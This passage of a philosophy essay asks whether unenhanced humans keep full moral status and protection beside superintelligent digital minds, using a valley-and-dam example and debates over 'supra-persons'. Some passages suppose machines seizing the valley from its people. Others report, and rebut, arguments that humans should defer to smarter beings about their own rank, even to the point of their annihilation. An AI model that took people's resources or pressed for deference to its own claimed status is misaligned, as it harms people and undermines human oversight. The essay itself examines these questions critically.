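# Moral Status and Protection of Unenhanced Humans in a World with Superintelligent AI

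## The question and the terms it uses

The moral status of unenhanced humans is a topic in ethics and law about what people would be owed if far more capable beings existed. An unenhanced human is a biological human whose abilities technology has not raised beyond the ordinary human range. Provisionally, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, though other definitions exist. Today almost everyone accepts that nobody may kill an ordinary adult, experiment on her or drive her out of her home because someone more intelligent would benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether that rule would still hold if there were beings far more intelligent than any human.

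Suppose a town of ten thousand people in a valley needs all the energy its dam produces. Superintelligent digital minds, which run as software in a data centre upstream, want the dam's whole output, and after that the valley floor for more hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suppose, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the dam could support either ten thousand people or 1.2 million digital minds. If its output were divided equally per head among populations of those sizes, each digital mind would get 99 per cent of the energy it needs and each person less than one per cent.

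Presumably, the townspeople can claim that nobody may move or kill them. Perhaps they can also claim enough electricity to live on, or ownership of the dam because their grandparents built it. They might demand a vote, though the 1.2 million minds would outvote them if each had one vote. These claims have different grounds, and everyday talk of "rights" and "personhood" blurs the differences.

### Standing, status, persons and rights

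A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, and not only as a means to something else. This wording comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, and Agar (2012) builds on it in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. A mouse has moral standing, so hurting it without a strong enough reason wrongs the mouse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone may crush a rock without any concern for the rock. Slashing a painting is usually wrong, but it wrongs the owner and the visitors, not the painting. The book chapter *Moral Status* explains that a painting has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for it.

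Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with moral standing counts compared with other beings. The reason against killing a human patient in a medical experiment is far stronger than the reason against killing a rabbit in one, and many people explain the difference by saying that the rabbit has a lower moral status. Authors do not reliably distinguish moral status from moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats the two terms as synonyms, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* uses "moral standing" to mean rank.

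The highest rank is usually called "full moral status". Its core, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a very strong presumption against interference. Others may not kill the being, experiment on it or make it suffer, even for the sake of another valuable creature or a good cause. The presumption can be overridden, perhaps when a very large number of lives is at stake, but those who override it still have something to regret. Immunity to permissible harm is this protection against being justifiably harmed for the sake of others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to aid the being and a strong reason to treat it fairly, but far more considerations can override the reason to aid than can override the presumption against interference. So the townspeople's claim not to be killed is stronger than their claim to the electricity, even before we compare them with the minds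 upstream.

In this literature, a person is a being with the capacities that philosophers usually take to give full moral status. On the account Buchanan prefers, which goes back to Kant, a person acts on reasons, is accountable to others and can hold them accountable. On a rival account, from Locke, persons are rational, self-conscious beings who know that their interests persist over time. Neither account refers to species, so Agar's imagined sheep, whose cybernetic modifications give it the mental powers of a human, counts as a person with a claim to the protections persons have. A newborn baby is human but does not yet have these capacities, although hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts that babies have full moral status. Because "human" and "person" cover different groups, an argument that protects all persons may leave out some humans, or the reverse.

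A right is a claim that puts somebody else under a duty owed to the holder. If a man borrows his neighbour's ladder and keeps it, he wrongs that neighbour in particular. The two have the same moral status, but the neighbour has a claim to the ladder that the borrower lacks. So rights can come from promises, ownership and family ties as well as from moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a child has a right against her own parent in addition to the right not to be killed, which she holds against everyone. This could matter a good deal in the valley. If the dam belongs to the townspeople because their families built it, their claim to it may not depend on their moral status at all.

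Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. A corporation has this capacity, so it could own the dam, sell the power and sue a customer who did not pay, and a court could fine it. But hardly anyone thinks a corporation counts in its own right. If shareholders wind up a company, its workers and creditors may have a grievance, but the company does not. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, therefore sets aside the "fictitious legal personhood" of corporations when he asks whether an AI could be a person. He uses "person" to mean an equal, with a claim to things like rescue, self-determination and a vote.

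A being can also have moral status without legal personhood. Slaveholding societies legally treated some human beings as property, but those people had the same moral status as their owners throughout. Moral status does not change when a legislature grants legal personhood to a piece of software or takes it away from a group of people.

### Three ways protection could fail

Suppose the people of the valley lose everything: the electricity, the land, perhaps their lives. Very different stories could lie behind that.

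The humans may have lower moral status than the minds upstream, which would then be supra-persons, beings whose moral status is higher than a person's. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who weights each interest by the status of the being that has it, so the same amount of suffering would count for more in a supra-person than in a farmer. Philosophers dispute whether any being could have higher status than a person. If one could, the townspeople's complaint against losing the valley might be as weak as most people now think rabbits' complaint is when a hospital is built where they live.

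The loss need not involve violence. Ordinary adults run political systems that some cognitively disabled adults cannot follow and that exclude children by law, and most people think ordinary adults are entitled to do so. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* extends this reasoning to beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation, who might have the same right to set up arrangements that ordinary humans could not take part in.

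Unenhanced humans could also lose out to digital minds even if both have the same moral status. A doctor with one dose of a drug gives it to the patient whose life it will save rather than the patient whose cold it would shorten, and nobody infers that the first patient has higher moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that someone who thinks death harms a human far more than a rabbit has a much stronger reason to save the human, even if the two have the same moral status. Digital minds could be favoured in such comparisons because there are so many of them, or because each is a super-beneficiary, a being that gains far more well-being from the same resources than a human does.

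A strict rule against sacrificing people would not remove this problem. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds could still have stronger claims to state aid and natural resources. In the valley, the grid operator sends the power upstream without using force against anyone, and it may be right to do so.

Humans could also keep all their moral claims and have nobody honour them. This has often happened to foreigners, women, racial minorities and disabled people, whose status others routinely denied. Shulman and Bostrom describe the practical problem as devising institutions that could protect humans indefinitely, even once highly capable machines outnumber and outpace them.

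This last failure could happen whatever the machines are. If the minds upstream feel nothing and have no moral standing, they cannot outrank or outweigh anybody in their own right, but they could still take the valley. (Some philosophers would give moral standing even to an agent without consciousness, so the fact that a machine feels nothing may not settle whether it has standing.) Quite possibly, nobody will know whether the machines have moral standing. Schwitzgebel expects AI systems that some people could reasonably consider persons and others could reasonably consider far less than persons. Treating such systems as persons risks sacrificing real human interests to entities with no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing to do so risks gravely wronging them.

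A remedy for one of these failures does little for the others. A proof that nothing can outrank a person would settle the worry about rank but would not change the grid operator's calculation. Responding to that calculation requires an argument about distribution: how much numbers and efficiency should count, whether prior ownership matters, and whether anyone should create such minds in the first place. Even a good moral argument is of limited use to the townspeople if whoever controls the dam does not care about moral arguments. In that case, they need courts, treaties, or machines reliably designed to respect people.

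Institutions could also protect humans even if the moral argument failed and humans had lower moral status. A durable settlement might still keep them safe in the valley, but their safety would then rest on law or compromise. Whether they were morally entitled to it would remain an open question.

### Where the question came from

The question started as a worry about biotechnology. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that political equality rests on the fact of natural human equality. He cited a remark Thomas Jefferson wrote near the end of his life, that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, and no favoured few are born in boots and spurs with a right to ride them. Fukuyama asked what would happen to political rights once technology could in effect breed both kinds of people. In a talk on the book in May 2002, he described how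 this might happen. Elites would get genetic improvements for their children first, their social advantage would become a biological one, and people around the world would no longer be similar enough for anyone to take equality for granted.

Fukuyama (2004) returned to the point two years later in *Transhumanism*, writing that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism, the movement to free humans from their biological limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed in a reply, *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, asking what specific argument, apart from vague disquiet, could justify giving up the benefits of enhancement. He identified the supposed conflict with equal rights as Fukuyama's objection.

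Fukuyama's worry arguably conflates two problems. If equal rights depend on people being much alike, then large differences between people might destroy the basis for those rights. Or the differences might only lead the advantaged to stop believing in equal rights, which would be bad in a different way.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan granted that technology might make people much cleverer and stronger, and asked whether it could also raise their moral status. He doubted it, because a being that can act on reasons and answer for itself is already a person, and doing these things better presumably wouldn't give it a higher status than other people. He admitted that being unable to imagine a higher status doesn't prove it impossible, but thought that anyone who believes in one should explain what it would be like. Agar replied that beings with a higher status are possible,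 and concluded that nobody should risk creating them because their needs would take precedence over those of ordinary people.

All of these writers had altered humans in mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the question to machines with two principles. Together, these hold that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came into existence. A machine with the feelings and intelligence of a normal adult would then have the same moral status as that adult. The principles also imply, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not go this far, that anything able to give an enhanced human a higher status than a person's could do the same for a machine. When they wrote, they could still report wide agreement that existing AI systems had no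 moral status. Shulman and Bostrom later put less emphasis on whether some beings have higher status than others, because they thought digital minds could have overwhelming claims even with equal status.

In 2002, Fukuyama thought that information technology did relatively little harm and needed little regulation. It now looks like the more likely source of the beings he worried about. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced on 21 November that all the steps were valid.

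Producing a mathematical proof is not evidence of moral standing, and mathematics is only one domain. But companies are now building systems that might one day raise the question of moral standing, and much of what is at stake involves ordinary government decisions. If digital minds had claims equal to a human's, governments would have to decide whether every copy of a program could receive a basic income or vote. Some US states have already passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

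## Whether any being could have a higher moral status than a person

According to Powell's *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, virtually everyone in this debate would agree that an animal's moral status would rise if technology gave it the mind of an ordinary adult, as in Agar's example of the sheep. They disagree about whether the moral status of a being that is already a person could also rise. If it could, the digital minds upstream of the valley might one day outrank the townspeople in moral status, roughly as the townspeople now outrank sheep.

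The philosopher Dick Timmer distinguishes two forms a higher status could take. There might be stronger reasons to protect a being's rights and interests, or more of its rights and interests might matter morally. Having more rights that matter often goes with a higher status, but it doesn't have to. For example, few people would say that adults have a higher moral status than children, even though only adults may vote.

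Raising someone's moral status is also different from improving her moral character, as Agar notes. If a drug made a woman more generous, she would treat other people better, but it wouldn't obviously follow that they owed her more than before.

### Buchanan's case for equality

Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise a person's moral status because he thinks persons have their status by being able to be accountable for reasons, meaning that they can give reasons for what they do and heed the reasons others give them. Enhancement could increase a being's capacity to do this, but he holds that increases above the minimum needed for that status don't raise it.

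Buchanan's moral equality assumption, which Agar quotes, is that all who have the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. On this view, having those characteristics to a greater degree does not raise a person's status, just as a superb driver holds the same driving licence as one who barely passed the test.

The assumption fits how people treat one another. Some adults plan carefully and quickly spot bad arguments, while others are impulsive and easily fooled, but hardly anyone concludes that it is worse to kill the careful ones. This shows that people accept the third premise, but it doesn't explain why they should accept it.

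Buchanan's best defence of this view came in a later exchange with the philosopher David DeGrazia. If a being can respond to reasons, he argued, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it like an object. They may coerce it only under certain conditions, and they may hold it responsible for what it does. Buchanan finds it hard to see how having even far more of this capacity could have consequences of comparable importance.

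Suppose a town council wants a farmer to give up a field. It has to explain why, listen to her objections and answer them. If the field belonged to someone who could follow a hundred times as many considerations, the council would need a better case, but it would still have to explain, listen and answer.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that persons' immunity to permissible harm comes in degrees, so a supra-person could have more of it. He is replying to another possible objection to a higher status, that persons already have this immunity and nothing can improve on it. His reply makes a higher status conceivable but gives no reason to think that a being could qualify for it.

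### Strong and weak thresholds

Agar accepts that personhood is a threshold but questions whether it is a strong or a weak one, using a classification from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability raises moral status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but much larger ones could.

Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that tests applicants in Spanish and places them in an introductory, intermediate or advanced class. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal in ability, since one may have barely qualified for the class while the other narrowly missed the advanced one, but they get the same lessons. A big enough improvement would move either of them into the advanced class.

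If the whole range of human reasoning ability above the minimum for personhood counts as moderate, then a weak threshold gives every human person the same status, as a strong one does. We therefore cannot infer from the equality of present humans which kind of threshold personhood is, because the two differ only in what they imply about beings we have not encountered. Similarly, if all the school's applicants had been intermediate students, its class lists would look the same whether or not it offered an advanced class.

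But the school offers an advanced class because there is more to teach, so Buchanan can fairly ask what more anyone would owe a being above a second moral threshold, and why.

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, supports weak thresholds with Stan Husi's objection to strong ones. If a being loses enough of any ability that matters to moral status, such as rationality, its status falls dramatically, but a strong threshold implies that gaining the same amount wouldn't raise its status at all. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously.

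Asymmetries like this are common, though. If a harbour loses enough water, its ships run aground, but adding the same amount doesn't make them float any better. This isn't puzzling, because we know the water is there to keep the ships afloat. A strong threshold in moral status needs a similar explanation, and Buchanan offers one: reasoning ability matters because it lets a being take part in giving and answering reasons, and persons already take part. Whether this is enough depends on whether anything else about reasoning matters morally.

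### Agar's argument for a fourth level

Agar thinks there is positive evidence that personhood isn't the top. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral status already comes in three levels. Rocks have zero status, sentient animals such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more.
2. The abilities that determine moral status have no upper limit.
3. So a vast range of possible ability lies beyond the human range.
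4. Three levels fall within the range of ability we know, so it is unlikely that the vast range beyond contains no further level.

To support the first premise, Agar imagines a burning building in which it would be a mistake to rescue a rock instead of a cat, or the cat instead of a person. He insists that the rock has zero status rather than no status at all. Someone who had to sacrifice either a rock or a person would know what to do, but someone asked to choose between a person and the concept of roundness would not understand the request.

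The second premise rests on Agar's view that practical reasoning is more like mathematics than English. English has a finite number of speakers, so in principle somebody could know everything they collectively know about the language, and nobody could then know it better. Knowledge of mathematics has no such limit, because there are almost certainly mathematical truths that humans can't discover.

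#### Why nobody can describe it

Agar argues that if there is a fourth level of moral status, we should expect to be unable to say what it takes to reach it. On accounts like Buchanan's, a being's level depends on a cognitive capacity. If we properly understood the reasoning that sets supra-persons apart, we could do it ourselves, at least haltingly, and so would be supra-persons, though less able ones. In the same way, someone who properly understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps of the proof with pencil and paper. A being below the threshold might notice that creatures like it suffer more often than others do, without understanding what justifies this.

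This seems too strong. A mediocre chess player can't see twenty moves ahead, but she understands what that ability is and why it would win games. Agar must also claim that nobody could see why an ability matters morally without having it. He concedes that our inability to describe higher levels is equally compatible with there being none. At best, his explanation removes an objection to supra-persons without providing evidence for them.

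Rakić (2015) argues in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own* that the fourth level can be described. Agar assumes that the relevant capacity must be cognitive, but it could concern the will. People often know what they ought to do and fail to do it. For example, a man might grab the last seat on the bus ahead of a heavily pregnant woman and not be proud of it. Rakić proposes that a being that always acted on its moral judgement would have a higher moral status than ours.

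The being Rakić describes is easy to imagine, but it is unclear why having a better character should make its life count for more. People who keep their promises deserve more trust than people who don't, yet a surgeon would be wrong to give them priority for a transplant.

#### Deferring to smarter beings

If people can't describe the fourth level, they need some other reason to believe in it. Agar suggests deferring to beings with greater powers of reasoning. He says it still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians tell him so. He also relies on the philosopher Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are those people would accept if they were ideally rational and fully informed. Cognitively enhanced beings would not meet that standard, but Agar thinks they would come closer than we do. So if they sincerely judged that they outranked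 us, we should give their judgement more weight than our own.

The bioethicist David Wasserman objected that this treats moral truths like mathematical ones, which experts eventually work out by reasoning. He called such faith in moral enlightenment extreme even for someone who believes in objective moral truth. Smith points only to the consensus that has gradually emerged on questions such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. Wasserman also doubted that enhanced beings would be likely to conclude, in good faith, that they had a higher status.

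I think Wasserman's first objection is right, and the difference between the two cases makes it stronger.

A student who doubts that 0.999 recurring equals 1 can ask for a proof that disinterested mathematicians can check. But enhanced beings who ruled on moral status would be judging their own rank and would benefit from the result. Agar's condition that they be sincere does little to solve this problem, since people sincerely believe many things that suit them.

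Rakić takes deference further, arguing that morally enhanced beings would make better moral judgements than we do, so if they decided to annihilate us, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive. This doesn't follow, because a doctor who makes better diagnoses than her students can still get one wrong, and a being that always acts on its moral beliefs may hold bad ones.

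No such beings exist to consult, so Agar has to predict what they would conclude, and he bases his prediction on the three levels of moral status that humans already recognise. Deferring to these beings therefore adds no evidence of its own, and his argument depends entirely on the induction from those three levels.

#### An induction from three cases

Agar calls his induction moderately strong and compares it with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Astronomers know of only one planet with intelligent life, but the universe is so large that many expect to find more. Agar considers his argument better because it starts from three observations instead of one.

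Only two of these three levels involve any moral standing, however, because rocks do not count morally in their own right. That leaves a single step, from sheep to persons. The ranking also rests on moral judgement rather than observation, and some philosophers reject the judgement that persons rank higher.

A bigger problem is that each known step up in moral status involves a capacity that was wholly absent at the level below, and the predicted step does not. Sheep have feelings, which rocks lack, and persons can answer for what they do, which on Buchanan's view sheep can't do at all. Endless improvement in practical reasoning would only give a being more of what persons already have. At most, the pattern suggests that a new kind of capacity might bring a new level of moral status.

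Some statuses also stop rising even though the trait they depend on keeps increasing. In many countries, people gain some legal powers as teenagers and the rest at adulthood. Nobody would expect someone who lived to 150 to gain a further grade of adulthood, because adulthood has already removed the earlier restrictions.

Gray observes that it would be very convenient if persons happened to occupy the highest level, but there may be an innocent explanation. Only beings that can give and weigh reasons can ask how beings rank in moral status. If that ability is the threshold, everyone who asks the question will be above it, whether or not a higher level exists. Agar's three cases give some reason not to rule out a fourth level, but they don't make one likely.

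### DeGrazia's dilemma

DeGrazia tried to meet Buchanan's challenge by describing beings who might have a higher moral status than ours. In his thought experiment, it is 2145 and a large population has changed itself through careful genetic modification. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages and have exceptional memories. They notice how their genes and upbringing incline them towards particular beliefs, and they are embarrassed to descend from creatures so prone to superstition and prejudice. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and so rarely suffer from weakness of will that they regard it as a psychological disorder.

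People disagree about the moral status of unenhanced persons. Some think that enhanced persons may almost never be sacrificed, but that unenhanced persons may be sacrificed whenever this would do the most good overall. Others think that personhood is enough for full moral status, so unenhanced persons have it too. A third group thinks that all sentient beings count equally.

DeGrazia was unsure who is right, but he argued that the enhanced have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. Buchanan objected that ordinary and enhanced persons can both be accountable, whereas dogs can't. DeGrazia replied that accountability comes in degrees. We can expect a well-trained dog to come when called and a small child not to hit other children. If a dog has a lower status than ours because it is only slightly accountable, the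 enhanced could reason the same way about us.

On what DeGrazia calls the Respect Model, sentient animals have some moral status, and persons, who pass a threshold, all have the same higher status. DeGrazia argues that anyone who accepts this model should also accept a second threshold, with the enhanced above it and us below. The alternative is to give up levels of moral status altogether. On his Interests Model, every sentient being has the same moral status, and differences in treatment depend on what each being has at stake.

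The Interests Model can explain many judgements that seem to require a ranking of moral status. If a lifeboat holding four people and a dog will sink unless one of them goes overboard, most people would throw out the dog. DeGrazia explains that the people have more to lose by dying. He also does not need a ranking to explain why he may drag his dog to the vet but may not force treatment on a competent adult, because only the adult can make an autonomous decision about her treatment. DeGrazia tentatively preferred this model but left open whether it could explain everything it needs to.

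Buchanan was not persuaded. He denied that even the cleverest dogs are accountable for reasons at all. This seems right, since a dog that comes when called can't ask whether the order was fair. Children are a harder case, because a five-year-old can offer an excuse and admit it was a poor one. Buchanan also thought the people of 2145 would be more admirable than we are but would not have a higher moral status.

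He then posed his own dilemma. If every increase in accountability raises moral status, there are indefinitely many ranks, including ranks among ordinary people. If there is instead a second threshold, DeGrazia has to say where it lies, which he hasn't done.

But Buchanan can't locate his own threshold precisely either. He admits that its lower boundary may be fuzzy, but thinks this does no harm because there are plenty of clear cases. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, argue that the fuzziness is a serious problem. A fuzzy boundary still has edges, where a tiny difference in ability makes a large difference to how others must treat a being. Natural laws explain why water freezes at a particular temperature, and an examiner's rules explain why a particular mark is a pass, but nothing comparable explains why one exact amount of reasoning ability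 should confer full moral status.

Floris and Timmer conclude that crossing a threshold can raise moral status only moderately, and that any large difference must come mainly from how far beings are from the threshold. They believe it is inconsistent to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals, and they give up the second claim. This brings them close to DeGrazia's preferred answer without imagining anybody enhanced. Kagan instead holds that any degree of autonomy gives a being some standing of the kind that grounds rights, and that more autonomy gives it stronger rights. His view easily allows for supra-persons, but it also ranks some humans above others unless something further rules this out.

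Douglas questioned whether avoiding supra-persons is a point in favour of the Interests Model. One being can be owed more than another because its interests matter more, or because it has more or stronger interests. The model excludes only the first. The people of 2145 would probably have more and stronger interests than we do, so they could still be owed much more. It is hard to see why this would be better for us.

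Douglas also pointed out that our reluctance to be outranked is no evidence that no being could outrank us. DeGrazia himself wanted a theory free of self-serving bias, and a theory chosen because it keeps humans at the top would have that bias. The Interests Model does have a drawback for humans, since it also gives them the same moral status as dogs. But Douglas is right that the model's benefits and drawbacks for humans have no bearing on whether it is true.

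### More of the same, or something new

Schwitzgebel describes two routes to a higher status that avoid some of these difficulties. On the quantitative route, a being has much more of whatever already matters morally, which could be pleasure and pain, rational capacity, or the ability to flourish through friendship, work and play. But nobody applies such a rule among humans. People who feel intense joy and misery do not deserve more consideration than calm people, and creative people do not have a higher status than dull ones. Theories based on any of these three capacities therefore seem to need a threshold at which a being has enough for full status.

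Schwitzgebel suggests that a being could get past that point if it had so much more that the difference became one of kind. This is another weak threshold, and it still needs an account of what changes at the upper line. He also suggests that the being's formal status might stay equal while its richer experiences gave it greater weight in practice, as when utilitarians put humans before mice, but that wouldn't be a higher status.

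The qualitative route is more radical. A sea turtle will never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be capacities that humans are equally unable to conceive of. Sea turtles perhaps deserve some consideration because they feel pleasure and pain, but less than humans because they cannot follow ethical norms. Schwitzgebel supposes that some future being might have a further property, Z, that humans lack entirely and that gives it a higher moral status.

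Someone who thinks only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can dismiss Z. Most people think several things matter, and they have no clear reason to suppose humans have all of them. This argument is better than Agar's induction, because it predicts another step of the kind we already know. But it shows only that supra-persons may be possible. It gives no evidence that Z exists or that greater intelligence would produce it.

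Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, thinks it is easier than some suggest to imagine new capacities that could give a being a higher moral status than a person. Some utilitarians distinguish persons from many animals by persons' desire to go on existing. Beings that were telepathic, lived for hundreds of centuries or enjoyed pleasures we can't imagine would have interests we lack, and those interests could similarly mark a further threshold in moral status.

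Sparrow also sees a danger in Buchanan's own view, because what people accept as reasoning depends partly on the abilities they take for granted. Children have some capacity to give reasons, but adults do not treat them as full participants. Similarly, creatures that lived for 100,000 years might regard us as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason at all. Buchanan's threshold would still be the highest, and everyone above it would still be equal, but the standard for accountability would have risen and humans would fall below it.

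The creatures may merely have stopped listening to the townspeople, without moving the bar. The townspeople could still give each other reasons and hold each other to them, so if accountability is a capacity that a being has in itself, they would still have it. Sparrow's argument works better if accountability is a relationship, since the townspeople might be accountable to one another but unable to take part in the creatures' discussions.

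Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that the Respect Model both allows for supra-persons and requires respecting them above ordinary persons. He keeps Buchanan's idea that full moral status is the highest there is. Sophisticated cognitive capacities give a being full status, while rudimentary ones give it only partial status. Once supra-persons exist, Terrill argues, our capacities are rudimentary by comparison. He concludes that supra-persons have full status, humans have partial status, and the belief that humans had full status was always a convenient fiction. He compares denying supra-persons their higher status to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she did not know basic arithmetic.

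This conclusion depends largely on Terrill's definitions. He defines post-persons as beings with a higher moral status than ours and then assumes that they exist, so Buchanan's equality assumption is false from the start. The step from "rudimentary by comparison" to "rudimentary" is also doubtful. When a chess prodigy joins a club, the other members become worse players by comparison, but they still play as well as they did before.

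The Kantian tradition that Terrill appeals to also counts against his argument. He quotes a statement of it on which a being can lose its dignity only by losing its personhood, and nobody loses personhood because someone cleverer is born. Treating the mathematician as innumerate insults her by misjudging her abilities, which is different from ranking her too low. Terrill's argument still supports the claim that if supra-persons had some further quality that deserved greater respect, a respect-based view would have to recognise it.

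### Could enhancement lower moral status?

Gray argues that radical enhancement would lower people's moral status rather than raise it. Doctors already treat some psychiatric disorders by stimulating the brain with implanted electrodes, and researchers can switch particular neurons in mice on and off with light. Gray speculates that much better versions of these techniques would let enhanced people control their mental states directly. They could select a calm mood from a set of presets, turn down their fear, or dampen pain before they became aware of it.

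Suppose a patient needs an organ and two hospitals each have a willing donor. The hospitals are equally good, except that only Hospital A offers anaesthesia. It is better to take the organ from the donor at Hospital A, who will suffer less. Gray compares this donor to an enhanced person, who can block her own pain. By the same reasoning, enhanced people on a sinking ship should board the lifeboats last, since they can face the icy water without pain or terror. They will also have experienced more in the same number of years.

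Gray concludes from these cases that the more easily a being can be harmed, the more protection it should have and the higher its moral status. Gray discusses an experiment in which a researcher bumped into college students and insulted them, and students from the American South showed a greater rise in stress hormones than Northerners did. On Gray's view, a difference of that size doesn't give the Southerners a higher status, and only a much larger difference across many dimensions would. Gray's view therefore also sets a weak threshold, but it gives the enhanced a lower status than ours.

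The cases don't support a conclusion that strong. They give a reason to spare whoever would suffer more, but that reason applies even between beings of equal moral status. A patient doesn't lose moral status when the anaesthetic takes effect, and killing her painlessly would still be a grave wrong. Another problem is that many animals seem more vulnerable than humans. Gray answers that their inner lives are probably less rich, and that if they turned out to be more susceptible to suffering, raising their status might be no bad thing. Still, the cases help correct the assumption that greater ability always strengthens a being's claims, since the less capable party sometimes has more to lose.

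### Which steps carry over to an AI

Most of these arguments began with enhanced humans, who presumably still feel pain and answer for their actions. A superintelligent AI might do neither. On Buchanan's view, its intelligence would then give it no moral status. If it could be accountable for reasons, it would be a person, with the same moral status as unenhanced humans. It would have to change its behaviour when given a good reason, not just explain that behaviour fluently.

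On the Interests Model, a machine that feels nothing has no moral standing. *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) argues instead that autonomy can ground moral standing even in a being with no welfare, for which nothing can go well or badly. The paper also notes that on some plausible theories, autonomy itself requires consciousness. If those theories are false, an unconscious AI could count in its own right, though showing that it counts for more than a human would take a further argument.

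Agar's induction is little help in judging the moral status of a machine with superhuman reasoning and no feelings. His three levels build on one another, since sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can both feel and be accountable. The machine would have part of what distinguishes persons from sheep but lack what distinguishes sheep from rocks, so we can't tell from the known levels where it belongs.

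It also becomes harder to defer to an AI about its own moral status. A company could train an AI to claim a higher moral status or to deny having any, so its statements on the subject would be poor evidence even if it reasoned excellently about other subjects. DeGrazia's comparison depends on the people of 2145 being morally reliable, but an AI could be far more intelligent than they are without being impartial or self-controlled.

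Gray's argument would carry over easily if it worked, since a program that feels no pain and keeps backups of itself is about as invulnerable as anything could be. Schwitzgebel's property Z might be likelier in a machine than in a modified human, because a machine's mind could differ from ours far more. Unfortunately, humans would have no way to recognise it. (He also describes a third route, on which AI systems that split and merge defy any attempt to count them as individuals.)

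Sparrow's worry about accountability doesn't depend on digital minds having any new property, or perhaps even on their being conscious. They might exchange reasons thousands of times faster than people can speak, in a form no human can read. They could sincerely accept that all accountable beings are equals and still find that the townspeople's replies arrive too late, and contain too little, to count as taking part in the exchange.

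## What humans would lose if higher beings existed

Suppose that supra-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, now exist. Unenhanced humans can still feel, reason and take responsibility for their actions as well as before, but others might now be justified in treating them in ways that used to be wrong.

Immunity to permissible harm is different from safety. A robber who kills a woman for her wallet does wrong, but her immunity does not stop him. A rabbit on an uninhabited island is safe from experiments but has little immunity, since most people think a scientist with a good enough reason could justifiably experiment on it. Someone who loses immunity may never be harmed, but if she is, she may have no complaint against whoever harms her. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) calls this loss a meta-harm, meaning the harm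 of becoming more liable to harm.

### How many lives for one

People often say that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, points out that few people believe this without exception, since most would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could stop the killing of a very large number of others. He also thinks absolute bans are arbitrary. An absolute ban on torture, for example, would forbid even the mildest act of torture to prevent a vast catastrophe, while a smaller catastrophe could justify an act that is very slightly less bad for the victim and so doesn't count as torture.

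McMahan concludes that inviolability comes in degrees, depending on how much it takes to justify sacrificing a being. People behave as if almost any human interest, even a slightly better meal, justifies killing an animal. Killing an innocent adult is justified only if it prevents a much greater harm to many other people.

For the sake of argument, he supposes that people may kill one innocent person only if nothing else would save roughly a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. He then introduces supra-persons, whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He finds it plausible that killing one human could be permissible to save only 950 supra-persons, or perhaps 900, while killing one supra-person might be permissible only to save 1,100 humans, or even 2,000.

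A simple formula, which McMahan doesn't offer, helps show what these figures imply. If one supra-person counts as much as *k* humans, killing one human is permissible only if it saves 1,000 ÷ *k* supra-persons, and killing one supra-person is permissible only if it saves 1,000 × *k* humans.

| Who dies | Who is saved | McMahan's number | If *k* = 1.1 | If *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human | Humans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
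| One human | Supra-persons | 950 or 900 | about 909 | 500 |
| One supra-person | Humans | 1,100 or 2,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| One supra-person | Supra-persons | none given | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose saboteurs are about to destroy the data centre above the valley, and the engineers can stop them only by opening a sluice that will drown a farmer. The engineers would have to leave the sluice shut if 920 humans were in the building, but could perhaps open it if 920 supra-persons were. The farmer has lost some immunity, but the loss matters only in rare disasters where the number at risk falls within a narrow range. For the life of a single supra-person to justify drowning him, *k* would have to be 1,000.

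McMahan also assumes that supra-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so each would lose more by dying. This makes the example harder to interpret, because these larger losses could explain why saving fewer supra-persons would be enough, even if everyone had the same moral status. If the supra-persons had no more to lose than the humans, it would be much less clear that saving 900 of them was enough.

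### Emergencies and opportunities

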